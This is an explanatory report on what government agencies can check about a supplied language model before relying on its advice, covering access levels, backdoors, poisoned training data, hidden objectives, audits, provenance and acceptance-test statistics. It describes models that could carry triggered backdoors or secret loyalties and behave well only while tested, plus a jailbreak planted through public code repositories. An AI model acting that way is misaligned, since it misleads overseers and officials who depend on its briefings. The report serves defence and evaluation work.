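# What government agencies can verify about a supplied AI model before trusting its advice

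## The supplied model, the three levels of access and what could be wrong with it

Government agencies now take summaries, analysis and advice from language models, computer systems that produce text in reply to text. Often the agency uses a supplied model, one that an outside company built and that the agency had no part in training. Suppose a defence ministry wants one for its crisis staff. A neighbouring state is moving troops towards the border, and four hundred intelligence reports have come in since the morning. The minister needs two pages explaining what the reports mean and comparing the options of reinforcing the border, waiting or opening talks. No official has time to read all the reports, so the model writes the two pages. Before they reach the minister, someone has to decide how far the ministry can trust them and what it could check to find out.

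The case is invented, but it is close to existing practice. Anthropic, the US company that builds the Claude models, has described national security agencies using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning. (The Pentagon has since turned to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.) Unclassified use is far wider. On 31 August 2026 the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, counted over 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial language models, among more than 3 million personnel. In late September a senior official spoke of more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The platform's uses include planning. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT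 is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) describes how nine writers in an Army corps used it to produce a complete exercise operations order in six weeks. The department says this usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

The US federal government's 2025 inventory of AI projects lists 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The agencies report these numbers themselves, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that some offices are unsure what to report. Counts of users and projects also don't measure how often officials acted on a model's recommendations.

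### What the ministry receives

A language model is one very large mathematical function. Its input is a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next:

P(next token | text so far; weights)

The computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The weights are the numbers inside the function that determine the probabilities for a given text. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them.

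Training sets the model's weights. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the developer's software runs the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet. This text is called the training data. After each batch, the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next token more probable. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, such as example conversations or answers that human raters have scored. A system prompt changes only the model's input. It is text that the supplier or the agency places before every conversation, such as an instruction to cite a report number for each claim.

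A ministry that buys ordinary software can ask for the source code and have a programmer read the rules the program follows. If somebody has added an instruction to shift the figures whenever a certain country comes up, a reviewer may find the line that contains it. A language model has no such line. Its code is readable, but it consists of general instructions for multiplying and adding that are the same for every question, and a single weight may affect answers about both the weather and artillery. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI systems, also draws this contrast, noting that security tools can flag modified code, whereas poisoned training data changes learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model to see how it answers a given question, but it is much harder to learn how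 it would answer all the questions nobody has tried.

### Three levels of access

How much the ministry can examine depends on what the supplier lets it see.

| Level | What the agency sees | What the agency can change | What the supplier can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access: the agency sends prompts to the supplier's or a cloud host's servers | The answers only | Its own prompts, and sometimes the system prompt and a few settings | The weights, any further system prompt, the filters around the model, and which model answers |
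| Weights access: the agency holds a copy and runs it on its own machines | The answers, the weights and the internal computation behind each answer | Anything in its copy, including by further fine-tuning | Nothing in that copy; only later versions, which the agency may decline |
| Training access: the agency can also see how the model came about | All of the above, with the training data, the training code and the records | The same as with weights access | Nothing in that copy, though the supplier decides how complete the records are |

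Each level of access makes different checks possible. API access is enough for acceptance testing, the tests a buyer runs on a delivered product before approving it for use, and for red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. With weights access, the ministry can add interpretability, a family of methods that examine a model's internal activity to learn what the model represents or is about to do. One of the simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on this activity to detect a single property. Training access makes it possible to establish provenance, a verifiable record of where a model and its data came from and who changed them. A clean audit is one that looks for hidden behaviour and finds none. Residual risk is the probability and harm of hidden misbehaviour that remain after the model has passed every check.

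Where a model runs is separate from the level of access an agency has to it, though the two are easily confused. A ministry may run a model in its own data centre under a licence that forbids anyone to inspect its internals, while a university can download a model with published weights and study it on rented servers. Military Times reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on GenAI.mil in an isolated government environment, and that OpenAI does not train its public models on the data. This arrangement protects the department's information, but the officer using the model sees only its answers, and the arrangement does not by itself entitle the department's engineers to examine the model's internals.

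Where a model is hosted affects what the supplier can do after delivery. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon has the chance to test them beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday reports that the same filing denies that the company can manipulate Claude on classified networks. Anthropic had a strong reason to stress its lack of control, because it was fighting the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, by contrast, presents it as a strength of the contract that the models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI keeps its own safety systems working and its security-cleared staff stay involved. Even if Anthropic's filing is correct in every detail, it covers only what happens after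 delivery, and anything already in the weights by then is carried onto the classified network.

### Five things that could be wrong

Training can leave a model with flaws that nobody intended, so that it confuses two regiments with similar names or cites a report that does not exist. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with deliberate faults. They define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, and split attacks on it into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests.

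Sabotage degrades a model's capability, so that it reasons poorly, works unreliably or wastes computing power. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is relatively easy to detect, because a general loss of ability shows up in performance monitoring and standard benchmarks. They also doubt that anyone would spend much on sabotage at current levels of AI capability, though they expect the incentive to grow as weapons programmes come to depend on AI.

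Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic bias as the least worrying form of subversion. A model that favours the Chinese Communist Party's account of events will do so consistently, so evaluators can expose the slant by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive subjects. In their view, governments mainly lack the staff and procurement rules to do this. They add that removing a bias is harder than finding it, because it is difficult to trace to particular passages among trillions of training tokens, and that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

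A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has deliberately put into a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a topic or a situation. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until its camera picks up a visual marker, then fails to engage the target. The ministry's model might summarise reports correctly for years and go wrong only when they concern one particular border. Backdoors are already feasible, and they are harder to find than bias because they can stay inactive throughout an evaluation.

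The last kind is a hidden objective, an undisclosed goal that a model pursues generally, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for hidden objectives that an attacker has installed for their own benefit. They consider these the gravest long-term threat and the hardest to detect, since such a model could change its behaviour to avoid discovery. They judged that current models lacked the awareness of their situation, the intelligence and the independence to scheme on anyone's behalf, but that models might acquire all three in the near future, so a ministry that signs a contract for several years cannot rely on that judgement for long.

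The ranking from sabotage to secret loyalty therefore reflects how regularly each fault appears. Poor ability shows up in nearly any test, and bias shows up in any test on the right subject. To find a backdoor, testers need a lucky or well-informed guess at the trigger. A capable model with a hidden objective might behave well because someone is testing it.

### Who could put it there

The supplier could cause any of these faults, because it selects the data, runs the training and decides which version to ship. Banerjee and Aarne ask for particular scrutiny of executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. An engineer acting alone has less authority but may still reach the fine-tuning data, which is mostly private, and can study the supplier's filters from the inside. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet fine-tuning data less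 strictly than text from the internet because the companies expect poisoning to come from outside.

An outsider has to publish text and hope that a developer's software collects it. The text needed can be a tiny fraction of the training set, but the attacker cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne leave open whether this method could produce anything as complex as a secret loyalty, though it could produce a simple backdoor. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, used text in public code repositories to plant a way around the safety limits of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model.

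A host, meaning whoever operates the servers, could without touching the training swap the approved weights for a doctored copy or tamper with the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the system prompt might contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. Hidden objectives could also arise unintentionally, from training that goes wrong. Banerjee and Aarne count models misaligned in this way among future attackers, since a developer that uses one to help build its successor gives it a chance to interfere.

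They regard states as the most likely attackers, and a state can use several of these routes, including breaking into a network, recruiting an employee and planting poisoned pages on the public web. The supplier's nationality is therefore a weak guide to the danger. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the duties of the US government's testing body, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and mentions backdoors only in connection with adversaries' systems. But a recruited engineer or a poisoned web page can compromise an American model too.

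### Why advice is hard to check

Advice is harder to check than code or factual claims. A programmer can run code on awkward inputs to see whether it does what it should, and although this may miss a subtle flaw, a second programmer can demonstrate the flaw once somebody suspects it. An analyst can check a factual claim, such as the number of brigades at the border on Tuesday, against the reports it came from. There is no comparable check for "reinforcing is the safest of the three courses". If the minister reinforces and fighting breaks out, nobody learns what waiting would have led to. Even sound advice sometimes ends badly. Luck would average out over hundreds of similar decisions, but a ministry faces few crises of this kind, and no two are alike.

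The ministry could ask a panel of experienced officers for recommendations and compare them with the model's. But the officers will disagree with each other, and when the model disagrees with the majority, the cause may be a slant, a mistake or a better reading of the evidence.

A two-page summary of four hundred reports leaves out nearly everything, so its selection can mislead even when every sentence is true and correctly cited. To detect this, an analyst would have to read all four hundred reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Some conclusions also appear in no single report. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes a software executive, Garrett Lee, on a hypothetical system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment data to predict which units will have readiness problems within sixty days. Lee was concerned about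 secrecy, but his example also shows why a reviewer may have no single document to check the answer against.

A model may also need very few slanted answers to do harm. Suppose the crisis staff asks it a thousand questions a year, and five of them bear on a decision where the options are almost equally good. If the model slants only those five answers, its average score on a test drawn from the same mix of questions would fall by about half a percentage point at most, which ordinary variation between test runs could easily hide. The slant need not be large, either. Calling an attack "unlikely" instead of "an even chance" could decide such a close choice, and a careful analyst might have written either.

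Ministries have always relied on human advisers, whose advice is no easier to verify than a model's. The difference is partly one of scale. A human adviser with a hidden loyalty is only one person, but copies of the same model may advise everyone in a ministry, so a colleague who might have objected to slanted advice is reading a summary with the same slant.

Banerjee and Aarne's confidence about systematic bias therefore looks too general. Repeated questioning works well for a model that recites a government's known positions, because evaluators can recognise those positions. But Banerjee and Aarne also list the danger of a system that consistently leads intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary's capabilities. This bias would be present in every relevant answer, with no trigger and no concealment. To recognise it, however, the evaluators would need a reliable independent estimate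 of those capabilities, and the ministry may have turned to the model because it had none.

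## Five views on what would justify relying on a supplied model

People who agree that a supplied model might be faulty still disagree about what an agency should do before acting on the model's advice. Some would test the model's answers, some would examine its weights, some would check how the developer made it, and some would judge it by who supplied it. Others think none of this is enough and would limit which decisions the advice can determine. Most people hold more than one of these views, but each view rests on a different premise, and a ministry with limited time and money has to choose which premise to depend on.

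### Test what the model does

An odd pattern in a model's weights can harm a minister only if it affects a briefing. If the model does well on the questions the crisis staff will ask, it is hard to say what else about it should matter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the access that auditors of AI systems need, treats the ability to query a system as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about that particular system. Testers can run the same test on any model, whatever its internal design, before anyone relies on the answers, and can easily repeat it. The paper describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Querying also exposes fewer of the supplier's secrets than stronger forms of access. The paper does not claim that queries are always enough, and leaves open when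 auditors need more.

The US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike adds that a model should be tested thoroughly in the environment where it will work, because generic public benchmarks are not enough. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects, such as Tibet. Tibet was irrelevant to the programming task, so an ordinary test of programming skill would have left it out and missed the effect. For the crisis staff, a relevant test would use reports like their own, the ministry's system prompt and the names of the states involved.

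A tester who finds a flaw this way can also reject the model without knowing who caused the flaw or whether anyone intended it. CrowdStrike, for example, thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained its model to write insecure code, and suggested that the effect might be an unintended result of political training.

The guarantee of faithfulness holds for the queries that testers sent. It extends to the queries that users will send only if those resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter and the model does not behave differently under test. These are reasonable assumptions about ordinary mistakes and about slants that testers know how to recognise, but an attacker who builds a backdoor is trying to make them false.

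### Examine the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for going further. It distinguishes several kinds of access. An agency has black-box access when it uses the model through an API, and white-box access when it has the weights. Grey-box access lies between them and adds some internal information to the answers, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. Outside-the-box access covers the data, code and records from training, as well as deployment details and the results of the developer's internal tests.

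Their objection to relying on queries alone begins with the number of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible prompts of just twenty tokens, and the ministry's prompts would run to many thousands of tokens, so testers have to guess which prompts matter. A query can reveal a failure, but Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about the rest without further assumptions. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

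Testers who have the weights can search for failures more efficiently. They can compute a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the probability of a chosen bad answer, while testers without the weights have to try changes and see what happens. Small changes are hard to make to text, because there is no token halfway between "border" and "harbour", but testers can make them to the model's internal activity instead. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures, including backdoors, may be easier to find there, because the model represents concepts more abstractly than the text does. They also recommend fine-tuning as a test, since a little further training can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

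Their case for interpretability uses the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. The auditor might read thousands of answers and find no difference, but the next answer could still contain one. The evidence would be stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model cannot tailor an answer to information that its internal activity does not carry.

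The example doesn't transfer easily to the ministry, though. A user's politics should be irrelevant to most answers, so an auditor can hope to find no trace of them in the model. But a model summarising reports about a border has to represent which state is moving its troops, so finding that information inside it would prove nothing. The auditor would need to learn how the model uses the information, which is much harder.

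Suppliers often object that this much access could leak their trade secrets. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and describe ways to limit the risk of leaks. An auditor could run analyses remotely on the supplier's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the supplier's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Auditors could also accept legal duties of confidentiality, as financial auditors already do. So an agency may not need its own copy of the weights to have someone examine them.

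Casper and colleagues also warn that a poor audit can do harm by creating unjustified trust. Banerjee and Aarne hold the same view, calling purely black-box evaluation insufficient for national security needs. The view fails, however, if current methods cannot detect a fault in the weights. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability tools are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyze large models thoroughly. They call white-box and outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient".

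### Verify how it was made

Banerjee and Aarne argue for tracking provenance because some faults may be easier to prevent during training than to find afterwards. Since a model's behaviour comes from its data, they want developers to record where the data came from, what filters were applied and who made any changes. They would require more than one person to approve a change to a dataset or the release of a model. They also want developers to sign saved copies of the weights cryptographically, so a buyer can check that the delivered weights are the approved ones. The signature relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does. With these measures in place, anyone tampering in secret would need accomplices or risk leaving a trace.

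Casper and colleagues add that a developer who must explain its decisions to outsiders has a reason not to take shortcuts. Records also help auditors trace a problem to its source and focus their tests on what the developer has not already examined.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough of this work. One of their four recommendations to the US government is a programme of staged attacks on AI developers. It is based on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The weaknesses it exposed helped lead to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. Under the proposed programme, intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' data stores and computing clusters. Private security firms would try to poison models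 on isolated test systems, since poisoning a real training run could ruin it. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer developers, and by the third year it could become compulsory for developers with federal contracts above a set value.

They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards, with three levels that depend on the attacker a developer should be able to withstand:

| Level | Size of the attacking operation | Budget |
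|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 experienced professionals | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | About 100 people over roughly a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | 1,000 people over several years | Approaching $1 billion |

The standards would cover attestation, which proves to users which model and system prompt they are dealing with. Another recommendation is a centre where developers and security agencies would exchange warnings about attacks, with protection from antitrust law. The last is for new programmes at government research agencies such as DARPA to study how to detect subverted models, secure training infrastructure and control untrusted models in use.

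Most of this would make developers harder to attack, but it would not give a particular agency the right to see the records of the model it is buying. The NIST standards come closest, because an agency could make compliance a condition of a contract. US civilian agencies already have a modest power of this kind. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 requires vendors to tell agencies how they built, trained or modified a language model, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). But the guidance is meant to keep out ideological bias, and it exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences. An American counterpart of the ministry's crisis staff would probably be exempt.

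A ministry that relies on provenance records must assume that they are complete and truthful, and that a reader would recognise anything harmful in them. An executive with the authority to order a secret change might also have the authority to keep it out of the log. Banerjee and Aarne concede that recording every step of training would probably create major storage bottlenecks, and they know of no technique for detecting several recent kinds of disguised poisoning.

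### Judge the supplier

An agency that cannot find out what is in a model can still ask who had the power to interfere with it. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, by three staff members of CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese companies have to cooperate with their country's intelligence agencies, without the legal process that a country under the rule of law would require. It therefore suggests that governments assessing an AI product's safety consider whether it comes from a country that can compel its developer in this way.

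The advantage of this approach over the others is that it does not depend on detection. A skilled intelligence service may be able to hide a backdoor from every examiner, but a rule against buying the model would still apply. The United States has used such rules before. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorization act, the annual law that sets US defence policy, banned certain telecommunications equipment, particularly equipment linked to the Chinese company Huawei, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

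Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, stated the view broadly in September 2025, when CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models weaker and less secure than American ones. He said that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", as quoted in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. His conclusion goes well beyond the tests, which compared one Chinese developer's models with American models and provide no evidence about a model from, for example, an allied country.

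Congress wrote a narrower rule, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The rule orders the defence secretary to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, from the department's systems within thirty days, and bars defence contractors from using it in their work for the department. For other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain US government lists, the secretary need only "consider" issuing guidance that excludes AI he judges to be a risk. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) makes the ban sound wider than this. The secretary may grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work.

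In an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public in October, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party products built on its models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Most of the department's reasons concern data. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, it collects personal information when people open accounts, and whatever an official types into its app could reach the Chinese government. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the worries about privacy and data collection could apply to American models too.

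Those reasons are strong against DeepSeek's app but much weaker against its published weights running on an agency's own servers, where prompts can stay. The department also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited had found flaws in the iPhone app. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security, as reported in Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

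A more serious difficulty is that recruited insiders and poisoned web pages threaten American models too. Banerjee and Aarne expect states to target the models that the US government uses. North Korea, they say, would have a strong incentive to plant a backdoor in AI agents if it learned that American officials relied on them. If they are right, banning Chinese models would not reduce that incentive, and might increase it by concentrating official use on a few domestic suppliers.

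A model's nationality can also be hard to establish. CrowdStrike tested a version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that had been further trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. It showed much the same bias as DeepSeek-R1, often in a more extreme form. An agency that buys software built on such a model cannot apply the ban unless the vendor discloses the model's provenance.

Supporters of exclusion can answer that the ban closes one route, and that they never claimed domestic models were safe. They can add that a government can investigate and prosecute a domestic supplier in ways it can't with a foreign one. These powers also have limits. Banerjee and Aarne say the US law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but they believe no court has yet tested whether the law on computer fraud covers an employee who subverts a model using access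 the company granted.

### Limit what the advice may decide

Even if no inspection can certify a model, an agency can still limit the harm its errors would cause. Banerjee and Aarne discuss this approach as AI control, a field that studies how to use models safely even if somebody may have compromised them. They compare it with "zero trust" in network security, where users inside the organisation must prove their identity just as outsiders would. The measures include logging what the model does, restricting it to narrow tasks, isolating it from other systems and reading its intermediate reasoning. They also suggest requiring independent systems to agree before anyone takes a high-stakes action.

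For the crisis staff, this might mean letting the model sort the four hundred reports and draft the options paper, while requiring an analyst to open the reports behind each main claim. A model from another supplier could summarise the same reports. The ministry could also forbid any recommendation on troop movements based only on a model's judgement. These limits protect against honest mistakes as well as sabotage, and against faults that nobody thought to look for. They need little cooperation from the supplier, and if the ministry finds a problem after ten months, it can stop using the model.

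All this assumes that the agency can see where the model's influence ends. It often can when the model takes actions. For example, an isolated computing environment will stop a program from deleting files elsewhere, but it doesn't limit how the model's advice affects a minister. A minister who has read only the model's two pages formally makes the decision, but the model's selection of facts may have largely determined it. Stricter limits help, but each report an analyst has to open takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

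Using several suppliers is also reliable only if their models fail independently. Banerjee and Aarne say that if one developer's model is compromised, the others will remain trustworthy and officials can use them to check it. But developers who collect text from the same websites might collect the same poisoned text, and two models with the same slant would agree with each other, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

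### Where the views are compatible

An agency could adopt all five, and Banerjee and Aarne's "defence in depth" combines several of them. Congress has taken a similar approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the 2026 defence authorization act sets up a team to write the Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models and calls for testing standards for public models in classified settings. It also requires guidance on weaknesses in the AI supply chain and a security policy that covers data poisoning, and it bans DeepSeek for the military and the intelligence agencies.

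Evidence gathered under one view often serves another. Testers can use training records to choose which subjects to try, and when a prompt makes the model fail, researchers can trace the failure through its internal activity. Test results can also support arguments against a supplier. After CAISI published its evaluation, Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped it would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers making a similar argument, that a model whose performance changes with politics is "a supply-chain risk". Good results are harder to use in a supplier's favour. The mandatory ban names the developer and sets no test, so it would still apply to DeepSeek even if the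 company produced a model that performed perfectly.

The views conflict when an agency has to choose between imperfect options. Suppose the ministry can get either a Chinese model with published weights, which its engineers can examine for as long as they like, or an American model that they can only query. Someone who trusts inspection has a reason to prefer the Chinese model, but someone who judges by the supplier would exclude it without examining it, because the examiners might miss something.

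### Where they part

Which of them is right depends largely on five questions of fact.

- Can testers find a trigger that nobody has told them about? If a determined search usually succeeds, API access may be enough for many purposes. If it usually fails, good answers say little about backdoors.
- Do the weights reveal what behaviour hides? A backdoor that stays silent in every test might still leave signs in the model's internal activity, and the case for demanding the weights is much stronger if examiners can recognise those signs without having seen the backdoor work.
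- Do the training records reveal what the weights hide? They might show a suspicious source or an unexplained change. But if poisoned text looks harmless even to a careful reader, a complete archive could still miss the attack.
- Does the tested model stay the same? A supplier that serves its model through an API can replace it the day after the ministry approves it, and the test results would then describe a model that no longer answers the ministry's questions.
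- How much does a clean audit prove? An audit that would catch nine backdoors in ten gives good reason for confidence when it finds nothing. One that would catch one in ten barely changes the odds, and the ministry would have to depend mainly on limiting what the model's advice can decide.

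## What acceptance testing through an API can establish

A careful acceptance test through an API can show how well the model does its ordinary work.

### Designing the test

The crisis staff first have to define what the model is for, in enough detail that an officer can mark most of an answer right or wrong. "Help with crises" is too vague to test. A better definition is "summarise up to four hundred reports on troop movements in two pages, cite a report number for each claim, and compare the options the minister has named".

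Officers who write the reports for a test case themselves can easily check the model's summary for omissions, because they already know, for example, that six of the reports matter most and that two of those six contradict each other. Experts write down what a sound briefing must contain before they see the model's version, so that a fluent answer can't change their view of the question. The test cases also have to be held out, meaning that neither the supplier nor the model has seen them. A real crisis from ten years ago therefore makes a poor test. The model was probably trained on accounts of it, and may recommend the course that worked because it has learned the outcome.

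The staff should set pass marks before anyone runs the model, because an office that wants the product will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. Some faults deserve stricter marks than others. The ministry might tolerate a model that misses one key report in every twenty cases but reject one that invents a single report number. The comparison of options has no answer key, so the staff can accept any recommendation that at least one of their experts would defend. This test catches wild advice but lets slanted advice through.

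One run per case is too few, since the computer picks each token partly by chance. Ten runs will show whether the model recommends waiting every time or only seven times in ten. The staff should also reword the question, shuffle the reports and swap the names of the states. Swapping names is especially useful for testing advice because the test doesn't require an agreed right answer. If the model calls an attack "unlikely" when one state moves twelve brigades but "an even chance" when another does the same, the name has changed the estimate. Officers then have to decide whether the difference is bias or a sensible use of information about the two states' past conduct.

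Finally, the staff record the model version, the system prompt, the settings, the test date and any files the model could search. Without this record, the agency can link its approval only to a product name.

### What the US rules require

US agencies work under three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The Department of Energy (2026) still cited all three in an acquisition letter in May 2026. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), requires testing before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A system can qualify even when a person makes the final decision, so the rule can cover models that only give advice.

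The memorandum expects that some agencies will have no access to a model's code, weights or data. These agencies must test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Giving the vendor the data is much weaker, because the vendor sees the questions in advance and the agency has to trust the score it reports. Small pilots are exempt from the testing rule, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the rule where it would seriously impede critical operations.

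M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, comes closer to the test described above. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), agencies must test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable, and contracts must let them test again at regular intervals. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they define themselves. This data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data in real use. The memorandum also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails.

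An agency can't easily keep test data secret when testing through an API, because each case it sends goes to the supplier's or host's servers. M-25-22 requires contracts to forbid vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. The agency can't verify from the model's answers alone that a vendor has complied, so it would be prudent to hold some test cases in reserve.

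The third memorandum is M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December 2025 as guidance against ideological bias. It requires agencies to request fairly thin documentation: an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to send feedback, and a summary "card" describing the model, system or data. An agency may also ask for the vendor's bias tests, its system-level prompts and details of any training done outside the United States. One bias test the memorandum mentions, comparing answers to paired prompts on political topics, resembles the name swap. Where practicable, however, agencies are to avoid compelling vendors to disclose weights. The memorandum will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

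M-26-04 and the other two memoranda all exempt national security systems, so probably none of them would bind an American crisis staff, though M-26-04 encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. For such systems, Vought refers agencies to the Department of War's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, and policies on particular high-risk uses, such as the directive on autonomous weapons. The standards that Congress has requested for testing public models in classified settings would be more relevant than that directive to a system that writes briefings.

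Civilian agencies can also share some of the work. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, runs USAi, which it describes as a platform where government employees can try AI models before their agency decides what to buy. In March 2026 GSA announced that CAISI would help develop clearer and more consistent tests for USAi. According to ExecutiveGov, the agreement covers ways to measure performance in operational settings, guidelines for assessment before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. With shared tests, each agency might not have to invent its own methods, but those tests won't include the crisis staff's reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft of CAISI's voluntary guidance, says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

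### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on any one case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance that it passes all n cases is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean result would be surprising, and statisticians commonly draw the line where its probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

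| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this rate would mean in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | 50 |
| 600 | about 0.5% | 5 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 0.1 |

In an earlier example, a model slanted five answers in a thousand. Six hundred clean tests would make that rate doubtful, provided the graders could recognise every slanted answer. If they would accept "unlikely" where "an even chance" was the better estimate, a slanted model could still pass every test, so the results put an upper bound only on the rate of failures that graders can detect.

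Few ministries could write 3,000 realistic cases, each with its own file of reports. A ministry could instead write 300 and run each ten times, but whether this gives as much evidence as 3,000 separate cases depends on why the model fails. If it fails at random, equally often on every case, then all 3,000 answers count as separate tests and the upper bound on the failure rate stays near 0.1%. If it always fails on some cases and never on the others, the repeats add nothing, and 300 cases without a failure support a bound of only 1%.

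Evaluators therefore need to state their assumptions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication also known as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that are often confused when results are reported as a single score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the set might have included. The crisis staff need the generalized figure, because the next crisis won't be one of their 300 cases, but that figure is less certain. When the researchers tested 22 models through APIs on three public benchmarks, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

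Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each system's ability together with the difficulty of each question. It separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, a distinction the ministry needs for its ten runs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example in which a group of language models averaged about 83% on both table problems and logic problems. Their repeated answers to the same problem were more consistent for table problems, so a repeat run would be more informative for logic problems. The method needs more assumptions than a simple average but offers some ways to check them.

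On one science benchmark, the difficulty ratings that question-writers assigned were only weakly related to how often models answered the questions correctly. Officers therefore can't assume that a model that gets their hardest cases right will also get the easy ones right.

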